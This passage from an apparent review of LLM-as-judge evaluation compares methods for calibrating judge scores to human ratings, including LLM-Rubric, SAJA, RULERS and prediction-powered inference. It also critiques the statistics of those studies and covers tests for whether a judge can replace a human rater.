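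The evidence for this explanation is limited. With 223 ratings, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.143 and 0.198 could easily be due to chance. Hashemi and colleagues did find the drop from 0.350 to 0.198 statistically significant. But they didn't test a plain average of the nine scores or an ordinary linear regression on them, so it's unclear whether the gain requires a neural network.

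The next table shows the results for each question on the real dialogues. The first column of figures gives the correlation between GPT-3.5's mean score and raters' answers to that question. The second gives the same correlation for an LLM-Rubric network fine-tuned on the question. The last column shows how well LLM-Rubric predicted satisfaction when Hashemi and colleagues left the question out. With all nine questions, that figure was 0.350.

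| Question | GPT-3.5 directly | LLM-Rubric | Satisfaction without this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.143 | 0.350 | 0.287 |
| Naturalness | 0.177 | 0.318 | 0.313 |
| Sources could answer the questions | 0.140 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| Claims have citations | 0.347 | 0.511 | 0.075 |
| Citations support the claims | 0.166 | 0.494 | 0.311 |
| Best sources cited | 0.191 | 0.387 | 0.192 |
| Redundancy | 0.030 | 0.279 | 0.348 |
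| Conciseness | 0.057 | 0.318 | 0.254 |
| Number of exchanges | 0.059 | 0.249 | 0.161 |

GPT-3.5 did best on whether claims had citations, which a reader can check by looking at the text. Its answers about redundancy, conciseness and the number of exchanges had almost no relation to the raters' answers. LLM-Rubric still predicted the raters' answers to these three questions moderately well, because it bases each prediction on GPT-3.5's answers to all nine questions and on the rater's habits.

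Removing the question about the presence of citations reduced the correlation for satisfaction the most, to 0.075. The remaining eight questions still include the one about satisfaction, which reached 0.211 by itself, so a network that ignored the other seven would have done better. The correlation also fell below 0.211 without the question about the best sources and without the one about the number of exchanges. These networks probably learned patterns in the synthetic dialogues that didn't hold in the real ones, so the drop in correlation is a poor measure of a question's importance to users.

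The zeros for dialogues without sources could have produced one such pattern. In the synthetic set, satisfaction averaged 2.3 for the chatbot with no sources and 3.0 for the other four. Knowing only whether a dialogue had sources would give a correlation of roughly 0.3 with satisfaction, not far below LLM-Rubric's 0.401. Part of LLM-Rubric's success on the synthetic dialogues may thus come from zeros that the software entered rather than from GPT-3.5's judgment. On the real dialogues, satisfaction averaged 2.67 without sources and 2.80 with them, and knowing only whether a dialogue had sources would give a correlation of about 0.08. The zeros alone therefore can't explain LLM-Rubric's correlation of 0.350 on the real dialogues.

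### Replacing the model's answers with human ones

LLM-Rubric could fail because its questions miss what matters to users or because GPT-3.5 answers them badly. To distinguish these causes, Hashemi and colleagues ran an "oracle" test, in which the network also receives the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions and predicts that rater's satisfaction. These are the correlations on the real dialogues.

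| What the network uses | r |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's probabilities (LLM-Rubric) | 0.350 |
| GPT-3.5's probabilities and the rater's answers | 0.717 |
| The rater's answers only | 0.625 |
| Both, without rater-specific weights | 0.582 |
| Both, with only an isotonic correction for each rater | 0.650 |

Replacing GPT-3.5's answers to the eight questions with the rater's own doubled the correlation. The questions therefore cover much of what determines satisfaction, and GPT-3.5's answers were the weaker part of the system, so Hashemi and colleagues suggest improving them, for example with a larger model. Even with the human answers, about half of the variance in satisfaction remains unexplained.

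The isotonic correction adjusts for how each rater uses the satisfaction scale, but not for how the rater weighs the eight answers. It recovered about half of what the network lost without rater-specific weights, so both kinds of difference between raters seem to matter.

The test probably overstates what a better judge could achieve. A user who leaves a conversation annoyed can give lower ratings on all nine questions, and the network can then predict satisfaction from this halo effect. A judge that reads only the dialogue has no access to the user's mood.

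A second oracle test avoids this problem by predicting each rater's satisfaction from the other raters' answers about the same dialogue. It needs several raters per dialogue, so it covers only the synthetic set. The network had no rater-specific weights, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.362 with the rater's actual satisfaction, slightly below LLM-Rubric's 0.401. Adding an isotonic correction for each rater raised the correlation to 0.482.

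Raters of these dialogues agreed very little. Kola and colleagues calculate an average rank correlation of 0.070 between two raters' satisfaction scores. Even if a stronger model answered the eight questions exactly as an average person would, it might therefore predict an individual's satisfaction little better than LLM-Rubric did, unless it also learned something about that individual.

### Probability calibration

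LLM-Rubric predicts a probability for each satisfaction score, so Hashemi and colleagues could also check its calibration by comparing these probabilities with how often raters gave each score. On held-out synthetic dialogues, the average gap was below 0.05 for each of the four scores.

This result is consistent with the low correlation but not with the low RMSE. Well-calibrated predictions have an RMSE close to the lowest value that their correlation allows, which is again about 0.75 for a correlation of 0.401.

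With well-calibrated probabilities, a company could send a dialogue to a person when the network spreads its probability over several scores, or look for unclear questions among the dialogues on which the network predicts that raters will disagree. But Hashemi and colleagues checked calibration only for the synthetic data as a whole, so the probabilities could still be too high for some raters or topics and too low for others. Calibration could also be worse on the real dialogues.

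### Getting one score from many predicted raters

LLM-Rubric predicts the score a particular person would give, but a company comparing two chatbots usually wants one score per dialogue. Hashemi and colleagues propose averaging the predicted scores of a group of trusted raters. This group can be smaller than the group whose ratings were used for training. For example, a law firm could train the network on ratings from many people but average only the predictions for its most experienced lawyers.

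Other tasks may call for a different rule. When lawyers search for documents relevant to a case, missing one can hurt their case, so the firm could use the highest predicted score instead of the average. A lawyer would then read every document that at least one trusted colleague would probably consider relevant.

Rater-specific weights can help even when the goal is only to predict the average rating. Suppose all three raters of a poor dialogue happen to be generous and give it a 4. A network that treats raters as interchangeable learns to predict a 4 for such dialogues. LLM-Rubric's rater-specific weights can account for these three raters' generosity, so it can still predict low scores from everyone else.

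LLM-Rubric needed relatively few ratings to learn its weights. With a random fifth of the training data, or about six dialogues per rater, it already did reasonably well on the real dialogues, and by 80% of the data it had almost stopped improving. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that further gains would have to come mainly from more questions or better answers to them, although ratings chosen to target the remaining errors might also help.

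The version of LLM-Rubric trained without rater-specific weights is the closest test of how well the method would predict a new rater. Its correlation on the real dialogues was 0.198, no better than the calibrated satisfaction question alone.

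## Later methods that calibrate several criteria at lower cost

LLM-Rubric sends nine requests per dialogue and needs the probability of every answer, which many commercial models don't return. Later methods also combine scores for several criteria, but with fewer requests, without probabilities or without human labels.

### SAJA

In July 2026, Kola and colleagues presented SAJA (Simple Approach to Judge Alignment) in the industry track of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. It works in three steps:

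1. A single request asks the judge for a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on every criterion. The broad rubric has six criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety and engagement) and an overall score. A finer version splits the criteria further, for example dividing accuracy into factual correctness and logical consistency.
2. People rate a sample of the texts, typically 100 to 500.
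3. A small model learns to predict the human label from the judge's scores. It can be a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, or something more flexible, such as a set of decision trees.

The table shows the main result for news summaries from SummEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Scores used | Rank correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Raw overall score | 0.60 | 1.46 |
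| Overall score after isotonic regression | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Broad rubric, fitted | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Finer rubric, fitted | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Calibrating the overall score alone accounted for 90% of the fall in RMSE but left the rank correlation unchanged. All of the improvement in ranking came from adding criteria. The final RMSE and the final Pearson correlation of 0.81 imply that the human labels have a standard deviation of at most 0.72. Giving every summary the mean human score would therefore produce an RMSE of at most 0.72, and the raw judge's RMSE was at least twice as large.

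The comparison gives several criteria two advantages over a single overall score. First, the overall score has only five possible values, so it produces many ties that additional scores can break. A probability-weighted mean might have broken some of these ties too, but Kola and colleagues didn't test one. Second, they describe the human label as an overall quality score, but SummEval's raters scored four qualities separately, so the label is probably an average of those scores. If so, a formula that combines several scores resembles the way the label was made.

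It's also unclear whether summaries of the same article appeared in both the training and test data. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Kola and colleagues held out about a fifth of the data, but they mention keeping related items together only for another dataset. The 304 test summaries are exactly enough for 19 articles, which fits a split by article but could be a coincidence. Any overlap probably had little effect, because the small model's input is the judge's scores, not the text. Ridge regression, which could hardly memorise individual articles, also reached 0.74.

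Kola and colleagues say that SAJA reaches 97.6% of the human ceiling on SummEval. They take the ceiling to be 0.758, the rank correlation between one expert's scores and the average of the other two. This is a benchmark for replacing one rater, and a judge can exceed it. The experts' average correlation with each other was 0.634, so by the formulas in the section on human raters, a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the average of all three.

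The choice of small model mattered much more on MT-Bench, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The raw judge's F1 was 0.78. With the finer rubric, one of six small models raised it to 0.86 and another to 0.80, but the other four lowered it. With the broad rubric, all six lowered it.

### SAJA on LLM-Rubric's dialogues

Kola and colleagues used LLM-Rubric's data to test whether a judge's full probabilities are necessary. The table shows how well each version predicted overall satisfaction.

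| Input to the fitted model | Pearson r | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities, separate requests | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Two likeliest answers, separate requests | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Likeliest answer, separate requests | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Likeliest answer, one request | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The two most likely answers were nearly as useful as the full probabilities. However, Kola and colleagues took those answers from stored probabilities and gave each a weight of one half. They didn't ask a judge to name its first and second choices, which might have been different. The last row is closest to SAJA as designed, and its rank correlation is 0.09 lower than with full probabilities.

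Combining the questions into one request didn't change the rank correlation, but this comparison may involve two different judges. The single request went to GPT-4.1, while the results for separate requests are identical to those for the stored answers, which probably came from the original GPT-3.5 judge. If so, the newer model could have offset a drop in correlation from combining the questions.

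In a simpler test, the methods had to say whether satisfaction was good (3 or 4) or bad (1 or 2).

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One calibrated score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| SAJA | 0.61 | 0.62 |

SAJA had the highest F1 but the lowest accuracy. The method in the middle row seems to give every dialogue the more common label. If 67% of dialogues have that label, this method would be right 67% of the time and have an F1 of 0.54, weighting each label's F1 by how common the label is. SAJA would then be right less often than a constant guess, although it is better at identifying the less common label. SAJA ranked a good dialogue above a bad one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

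### RULERS

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, introduce RULERS, which makes the judge support its scores with quotations:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped by quality, with rules for what counts as evidence. The software locks this checklist and uses it for every text.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. The software checks that the quoted words appear where the judge says they do, and combines the marks into a score for each quality.
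3. A ridge regression predicts the human score from the quality scores and a few other signals, using 200 human labels. Quantile matching then gives the predictions the same distribution as the human scores.

In one example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who took aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave the essay a 2 for stating a clear position and a 1 for spelling and grammar, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The essay's scores for the four qualities were 4, 4, 3 and 3, which the fitted function combined into a 4, matching the human score. The software can confirm that the quoted words are in the essay, but not that they justify the mark.

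Hong and colleagues also applied the fitting procedure to simpler judges. The table shows QWK with GPT-4o-mini. CheckEval is an earlier method that adds up answers to a checklist.

| Dataset | One overall score, raw | One overall score, fitted | CheckEval, fitted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (school essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
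| WebNLG (text written from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |

RULERS has a clear advantage only on the two essay sets. On the other two, its lead over the fitted checklist is about one standard error or less. The essay baseline may also be weak. With Llama-3.1-70B, Hong and colleagues got a QWK of 0.480 for one overall score on ASAP 2.0. Kucia and colleagues got 0.601 with the same model and a full scoring guide, but on a different selection of essays.

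Text length may explain part of RULERS' advantage. Its regression uses length along with the quality scores and the judge's confidence, while the fitted baselines use only their final score. Longer school essays tend to get higher marks, so length could help most on the sets where RULERS did best. Hong and colleagues didn't test RULERS without length or add length to the baselines.

They did remove other parts of the method one at a time. On ASAP 2.0, QWK fell from 0.708 to 0.677 without locking, 0.683 without evidence and 0.657 without matching the human distribution. Each removal lowered QWK on every dataset, but most of the drops are small compared with their standard errors. The clearest drop was on WebNLG, where QWK fell from 0.614 to 0.504 without distribution matching.

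Distribution matching can raise QWK without helping the judge distinguish good texts from bad ones. Predictions that minimise squared error have only r times the human spread, which gives

QWK = 2r² ÷ (1 + r²)

Rescaling the predicted scores to match the spread of human scores raises QWK to the correlation r, but makes errors on individual texts larger. At r = 0.71, QWK rises from 0.67 to 0.71, close to the change on ASAP 2.0.

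### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

Comparing two texts doesn't show how good either one is. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with a rubric to solve this problem for search results. The method grades how relevant a document is to a query, not how well it is written.

The judge reads ten documents at a time and scores each for relevance to the same query. The software keeps only the differences between the scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one document beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Adding 3 to the strength of every document for one query changes none of these probabilities, so an excellent document for one query and a poor document for another can both have a strength of 2.

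To put all the queries on one scale, the judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. They ask whether it is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the particular thing in the query, answers the query directly and treats the topic in depth. The model then fits

P(yes) = σ(c × (a + b × strength − d))

Here σ is the logistic function, a and b are specific to the query, and c and d are specific to the question. The question's difficulty is d, and c sets how sharply the probability rises with quality. The calibrated score is a + b × strength. For any query in one collection, a document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has a 98% chance of counting as on topic, a 50% chance of counting as a direct answer and a 9% chance of counting as an in-depth treatment.

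Schmidt and colleagues tested the scores against grades from 46 paid annotators. For each query, they compared the average score of its documents with the average human grade. The rank correlation across queries was 0.538 for the raw strengths and 0.795 after calibration. Because b is positive, calibration can't change the order of documents within a query, so the gain comes entirely from making scores comparable across queries.

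The fit uses only the judge's own answers, and the human grades serve only as a test, so this isn't calibration to human ratings. The annotators' questions were designed to resemble the judge's, which probably helped the agreement. The same approach might work for essays on different topics, with comparisons within each topic and a rubric shared across topics, but Schmidt and colleagues tested only search results.

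### Requests, labels and running costs

| Method | Requests to the judge | Human labels for fitting | Needs probabilities | Human-rated test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Rubric | 9 per dialogue | 741 questionnaires | Yes | Cross-validation, then 223 real dialogues |
| SAJA on SummEval | 1 per summary | About 1,200 | No | 304 summaries |
| RULERS | 1 per text, plus 1 to write the checklist | 200 | No | 611 to 7,421 texts per dataset |
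| Rubric-Calibrated Preferences | Many per query, each covering 10 documents | None | No | 2,268 documents |

Kola and colleagues estimate that grading a million items with 500 tokens of context each would cost $2,340 with SAJA and $11,340 with LLM-Rubric's nine requests. The gap could be smaller in practice, since Rao and Callison-Burch found separate requests raised the cost by only about 80% for two of their judges. A single request can also be long. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, while a request for one overall score used 1,400.

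For a smaller evaluation, human labels usually cost much more than running the judge. By the same estimate, SAJA would save about $90 on 10,000 texts, but 200 labels would cost $1,000 at $5 each, the price Mikhailov and colleagues paid for one annotated pair.

The number of labels these methods need varies widely. On SummEval, SAJA reached a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with about 240 labels and 0.81 with five times as many. On MT-Bench, SAJA did no better than chance with a fifth of the training labels. RULERS reached a QWK of 0.693 on ASAP 2.0 with 50 labels and 0.708 with 200. But on SummHF, with either 50 or 100 labels, it did worse than one fitted overall score.

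Stronger judges may need more labels before calibration improves their accuracy. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) has judges compare pairs of replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and learns a weight for each attribute. With 32 labels from each of 17 sources, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points for the small Qwen3.5-4B but fell by 0.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model needed 128 labels per source to improve.

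An evaluator with no labels can ask a model which of two criteria matters more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) turns these comparisons into weights and reports that they predict preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. Ten criteria require 45 comparisons. According to the paper, the model may lack the knowledge to tell which criteria matter in specialised fields such as healthcare.

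Ratings can be reused when the judge changes. Züfle and colleagues provide a fixed set of 32 rated conversations, so anyone can run a new judge on them and refit its single score without collecting more ratings. A new task takes more work, because its rubric and rating scale may differ. Subasic and colleagues list fitting one correction across different rubrics as an open problem.

### Using a better judge instead

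Money spent on labels could instead pay for a stronger judge. None of these studies compares the two options at equal cost, but several allow a rough comparison. This table shows the QWK for a small judge using RULERS and for a much larger one that gives a raw overall score.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B with RULERS | Llama-3.1-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.683 | 0.480 |
| DREsS | 0.557 | 0.297 |
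| WebNLG | 0.590 | 0.645 |
| SummHF | 0.206 | 0.426 |

The small judge did better on essays, and the large one did better on the other two sets. SAJA's results on SummEval are also mixed. With fitting, the open model Qwen-9B reached a rank correlation of 0.70, above raw GPT-4.1's 0.60. But fitted GPT-4.1 Nano reached only 0.59, below raw GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.65. The worst fitted judge had an RMSE of 0.53, while the best raw judge had 1.18. A better model can therefore sometimes replace calibration for ranking texts, but these models couldn't replace it for matching the human scale.

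In the study by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B with fitted weights matched the raw 27B model at 70.8% accuracy. The smaller model used 256 labels per source. It also needed 174 requests per pair, because it compared the replies on each of the 87 attributes in both orders. The larger model would probably be cheaper to run. Cutting the list to six attributes gave the smaller model 70.9%, but choosing and weighting those six used all the training labels.

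Fitting improved all 21 judges in that study, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters, and raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. Among the Qwen models, the stronger 27B version gained 3.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the 4B version. Some of the reference labels came from AI systems or benchmarks rather than people, so the study doesn't measure agreement with human preferences alone.

A stronger judge can also make the criterion scores themselves more accurate. This matters because learned weights can't correct for a factual error that the judge missed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) replaced Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and, without fitting, raised the share of exactly correct orderings from 75.3% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 14.9% to 37.0% on another.

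Even a more capable model needs information about whose standards to apply. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* found that making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap between its agreement with SummEval's experts and its agreement with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. Labels from the intended raters provide information about their standards that a larger model may lack.

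## Testing a calibrated judge and using it to estimate averages

An editor with 10,000 news summaries could use a calibrated judge to decide which ones to publish, to compare two models that write summaries, or to estimate how many summaries contain a serious error. A judge can be good enough for one of these uses but not for the others.

To decide about a single summary, the editor needs the judge's error on that summary to be small. When the editor compares two models over many texts, random errors largely average out, and an offset cancels if it is the same for both models, which it isn't if the judge overrates one model's style. When estimating a total, the editor can tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as human labels show how common each kind of mistake is.

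*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people score model-written reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. All six ranked the three test settings in the same order, but each judge's scores for individual texts correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. The human raters agreed very little on some criteria, so noisy labels explain part of the low correlation. The shared ranking is only modest evidence of agreement, because three settings can be ranked in just six ways.

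### A held-out test

Held-out data should not have been used to adjust anything, including the judge's prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 human-labelled outputs to tune a judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. The labellers couldn't see the judge's first scores or which model wrote each output. An evaluator who also fits a correction needs a third set of labels, or cross-validation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate tuning data from test data.

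Related texts, such as SummEval's 16 summaries of each article, belong in the same set. Otherwise a flexible function can learn something about an article that won't help with new ones. Results from related texts are also less certain than results from the same number of unrelated texts. If errors on summaries of the same article have a correlation of 0.2, 320 summaries of 20 articles measure the average error only about as precisely as 80 unrelated summaries (320 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2)). To get a margin of error that accounts for this correlation, the evaluator can repeatedly draw articles at random, with replacement, along with all their summaries, and recalculate the results each time.

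The test should compare the corrected judge with the raw judge and with a constant guess. In an invented example, the human labels have a spread of 1.0 and the raw scores a spread of 0.8.

| | Offset | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every text | 0.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Raw judge | +0.4 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| After straight-line correction | 0.0 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The correction brings the error 22% below that of the constant guess. With 200 unrelated texts, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.53 to 0.70. Whether that correlation is good depends on the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a judge could reach given the noise in the human ratings, so the evaluator should also report how well the raters agree.

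### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't settle whether a judge can replace a human rater. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them. For ratings on a scale, the distance is the RMSE.
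2. Count the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the judge. It is 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
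4. Repeat this for every rater, and adjust for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people give a summary 2, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 4.

| Left-out rating | Remaining ratings | Judge's distance | Rater's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 0.71 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

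The judge is closer in two comparisons and ties in the third.

Because of the margin, a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the raters. If the judge is at least as close as a rater on 70 of 100 texts, and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 75, the p-value before adjustment for multiple tests is about 0.02 with the margin for experts and 0.25 with the margin for crowdworkers. A judge with the same scores can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the evaluator classifies the raters as experts or crowdworkers.

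Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, but most passed on restaurant reviews and climate articles. With four rated examples in the prompt, two models won against more than half of the SummEval raters on average across repeated samples of 100 items.

The SummEval results also show a weakness of the test. Mistral-7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, the lowest of the six models, but it matched or beat the left-out rater most often, in 62% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but matched or beat the left-out rater in only 48% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the labels. When most texts get the same rating, a judge that nearly always gives that rating will usually be close to people even if it can't tell good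 texts from bad ones. Running the same test on a judge that always gives the same rating would reveal the problem.

### When different people rated different texts

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each rating and many ratings from each person. Crowdworkers often rate only a few texts each, and some datasets don't identify their raters. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the older test's requirements.

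Their version compares groups of ratings instead of individual raters. It draws texts at random with replacement, picks three human ratings for each, and measures the agreement among them with Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and measures agreement again. After many repetitions, the judge passes if agreement rarely falls by more than an allowed margin. The default margin is a 10% increase in disagreement. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included must almost always be at least 0.56.

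About 100 texts were often enough. With a standard reasoning-first prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). Using the best of five prompts for each combination raises this to 47%, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results favours the judges. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to match.

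Each text still needs at least three ratings, even if they come from different people. Passing the test shows only that the judge can supply one rating in three, not that it can replace all three raters. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a small group of raters, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

Some projects have even less overlap. In *Auto-Features* (2026), which matches phrases in car descriptions to a list of features, only 108 of the 1,301 tasks had answers from two people, while the model repeated all 1,301. Agreement was 0.682 between the model and a person and 0.641 between two people, but these figures come from different sets of tasks. *Auto-Features* therefore claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

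### Correcting an average

An average can be accurate even if the judge is too unreliable to grade single texts. Suppose the judge's mean score for all 10,000 summaries is 3.9. The editor picks 200 at random for people to rate. On those 200, the judge's mean is 3.8 and the human mean is 3.4, so the judge is 0.4 too lenient. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this offset from the mean for the whole collection:

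corrected mean = 3.9 + (3.4 − 3.8) = 3.5

The human ratings alone would give 3.4. The corrected figure is higher because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 summaries happened to be slightly worse than the rest.

If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the mean of 200 scores has a standard error of 1.0 ÷ √200, or 0.071. The standard error of the corrected mean depends mainly on how much the differences between judge and human scores vary, because the judge's mean over 10,000 texts adds almost no uncertainty. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 ÷ √200, or 0.057. Reaching 0.057 with human ratings alone would take about 312 of them, so using the judge saves about 112 ratings.

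A poor judge makes the plain correction worse than no judge at all. If its scores have the same spread as the human scores but a correlation of only 0.3 with them, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.18 and the standard error rises to 0.084. A refinement called power tuning prevents this by giving the judge less weight:

corrected mean = human mean + w × (judge's mean on all texts − judge's mean on the sample)

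The best w is the slope of the straight line that predicts human scores from the judge's. For the judge in the held-out test above, w is 0.78 and the corrected mean is 3.48. If the judge's scores don't help predict human scores, w is near zero and the corrected mean is close to the human mean.

With the best weight and very many judge scores, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n ÷ (1 − r²) human labels would without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. With 200 human labels, an r² of 0.4 gives the precision of 333 labels, and an r² of 0.2 gives the precision of 250. Small samples make the weight uncertain, and Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

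The 200 summaries must be a random sample, or the editor must know each summary's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), people labelled equal numbers of images for each combination of experimental group and judge score. This overrepresented rare scores, and ignoring it would have distorted the judge's estimated offset by more than 0.38 points in one group.

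Evaluators can also use the judge's scores to help choose which texts people check, as long as the selection stays partly random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with simulated judges. The method's error guarantees held even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items, because the guarantees depend on the random selection and not on the judges' accuracy.

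### Comparing two systems

Suppose people would rate two models' summaries equally, but the judge overrates one model by 0.1 points. With 1,000 summaries from each model and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.036, so a standard test on the raw scores would find a significant difference that doesn't exist. More summaries would make the false result look more certain.

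A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias is easy to detect when a judge has little random error. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combined several judges, kept a held-out set and had two people rate a random subset, but the raw scores still produced a false finding.

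Estimating the judge's offset separately for each model fixes this, but it requires many labels. With 100 rated summaries per model and the same 0.8 standard deviation for differences between judge and human scores, the corrected difference between two models has a standard error of 0.11, so a real gap of 0.1 would usually go undetected.

When there are many systems to compare, a correction fitted to human labels for some of them can be applied to the rest. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a regression fitted to human annotations of feedback on faulty Python programs. Annotating feedback from five models took about 200 person-hours and reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of judges. The method may do less well on prose, because the quality of an essay is harder to verify than feedback on a program.

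### Rare faults

Overall agreement is especially misleading when faults are rare. If 1% of the summaries name the wrong person, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. Google's guidance on LLM judges therefore recommends measures that correct for chance agreement (described in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) also criticises the common practice of reporting only how often judges and people agree.

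Now suppose a judge catches 90% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person named | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No such error | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of the summaries, nearly six times the true share, and only 90 of its 585 flags (15%) are correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) makes a similar calculation from an experiment with deliberately inserted medical errors. If 1% of cases contained an error, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% of cases did.

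If the editor knows both error rates, a formula recovers the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the editor mistakenly thinks the rate is 4%, the formula gives a share of 2.2%, and at 6% it gives a negative share. An estimate of the rate from 500 correct summaries has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the share of faults itself. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by adding limits on how good or bad the judge can plausibly be, but this introduces a small bias. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

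Prediction-powered inference does little better here, because the correlation between flags and real faults is only 0.36 (r² = 0.13). For the share of faults, checking all 585 flagged summaries and a random 500 of the others would give a standard error less than half as large as checking the same number at random. It would also give the editor a list of 90 errors to fix.

### MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, changed 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a false claim. The judges had raised so many false alarms that the company's analysts struggled to find the real failures.

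The company chose a model for each judge and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive failures count. Most judges now run several times, up to five, and raise an alarm only if every run finds the failure. With three independent runs, this rule would cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to about 0.01%, but it would also lower the share of real failures caught from 90% to 73%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect on both rates is smaller.

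On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. The new judges raised 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision (the share of flags that are correct) rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set.

The improvement is probably large, but the exact figures are uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned and tested the judges on the same cases, with no held-out set. They checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so the check of the old flags may have dismissed some real failures. The severe cases were deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many moderate failures the new judges miss. Because the company made all the changes together, the results don't show which helped most.

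### Sending uncertain cases to people

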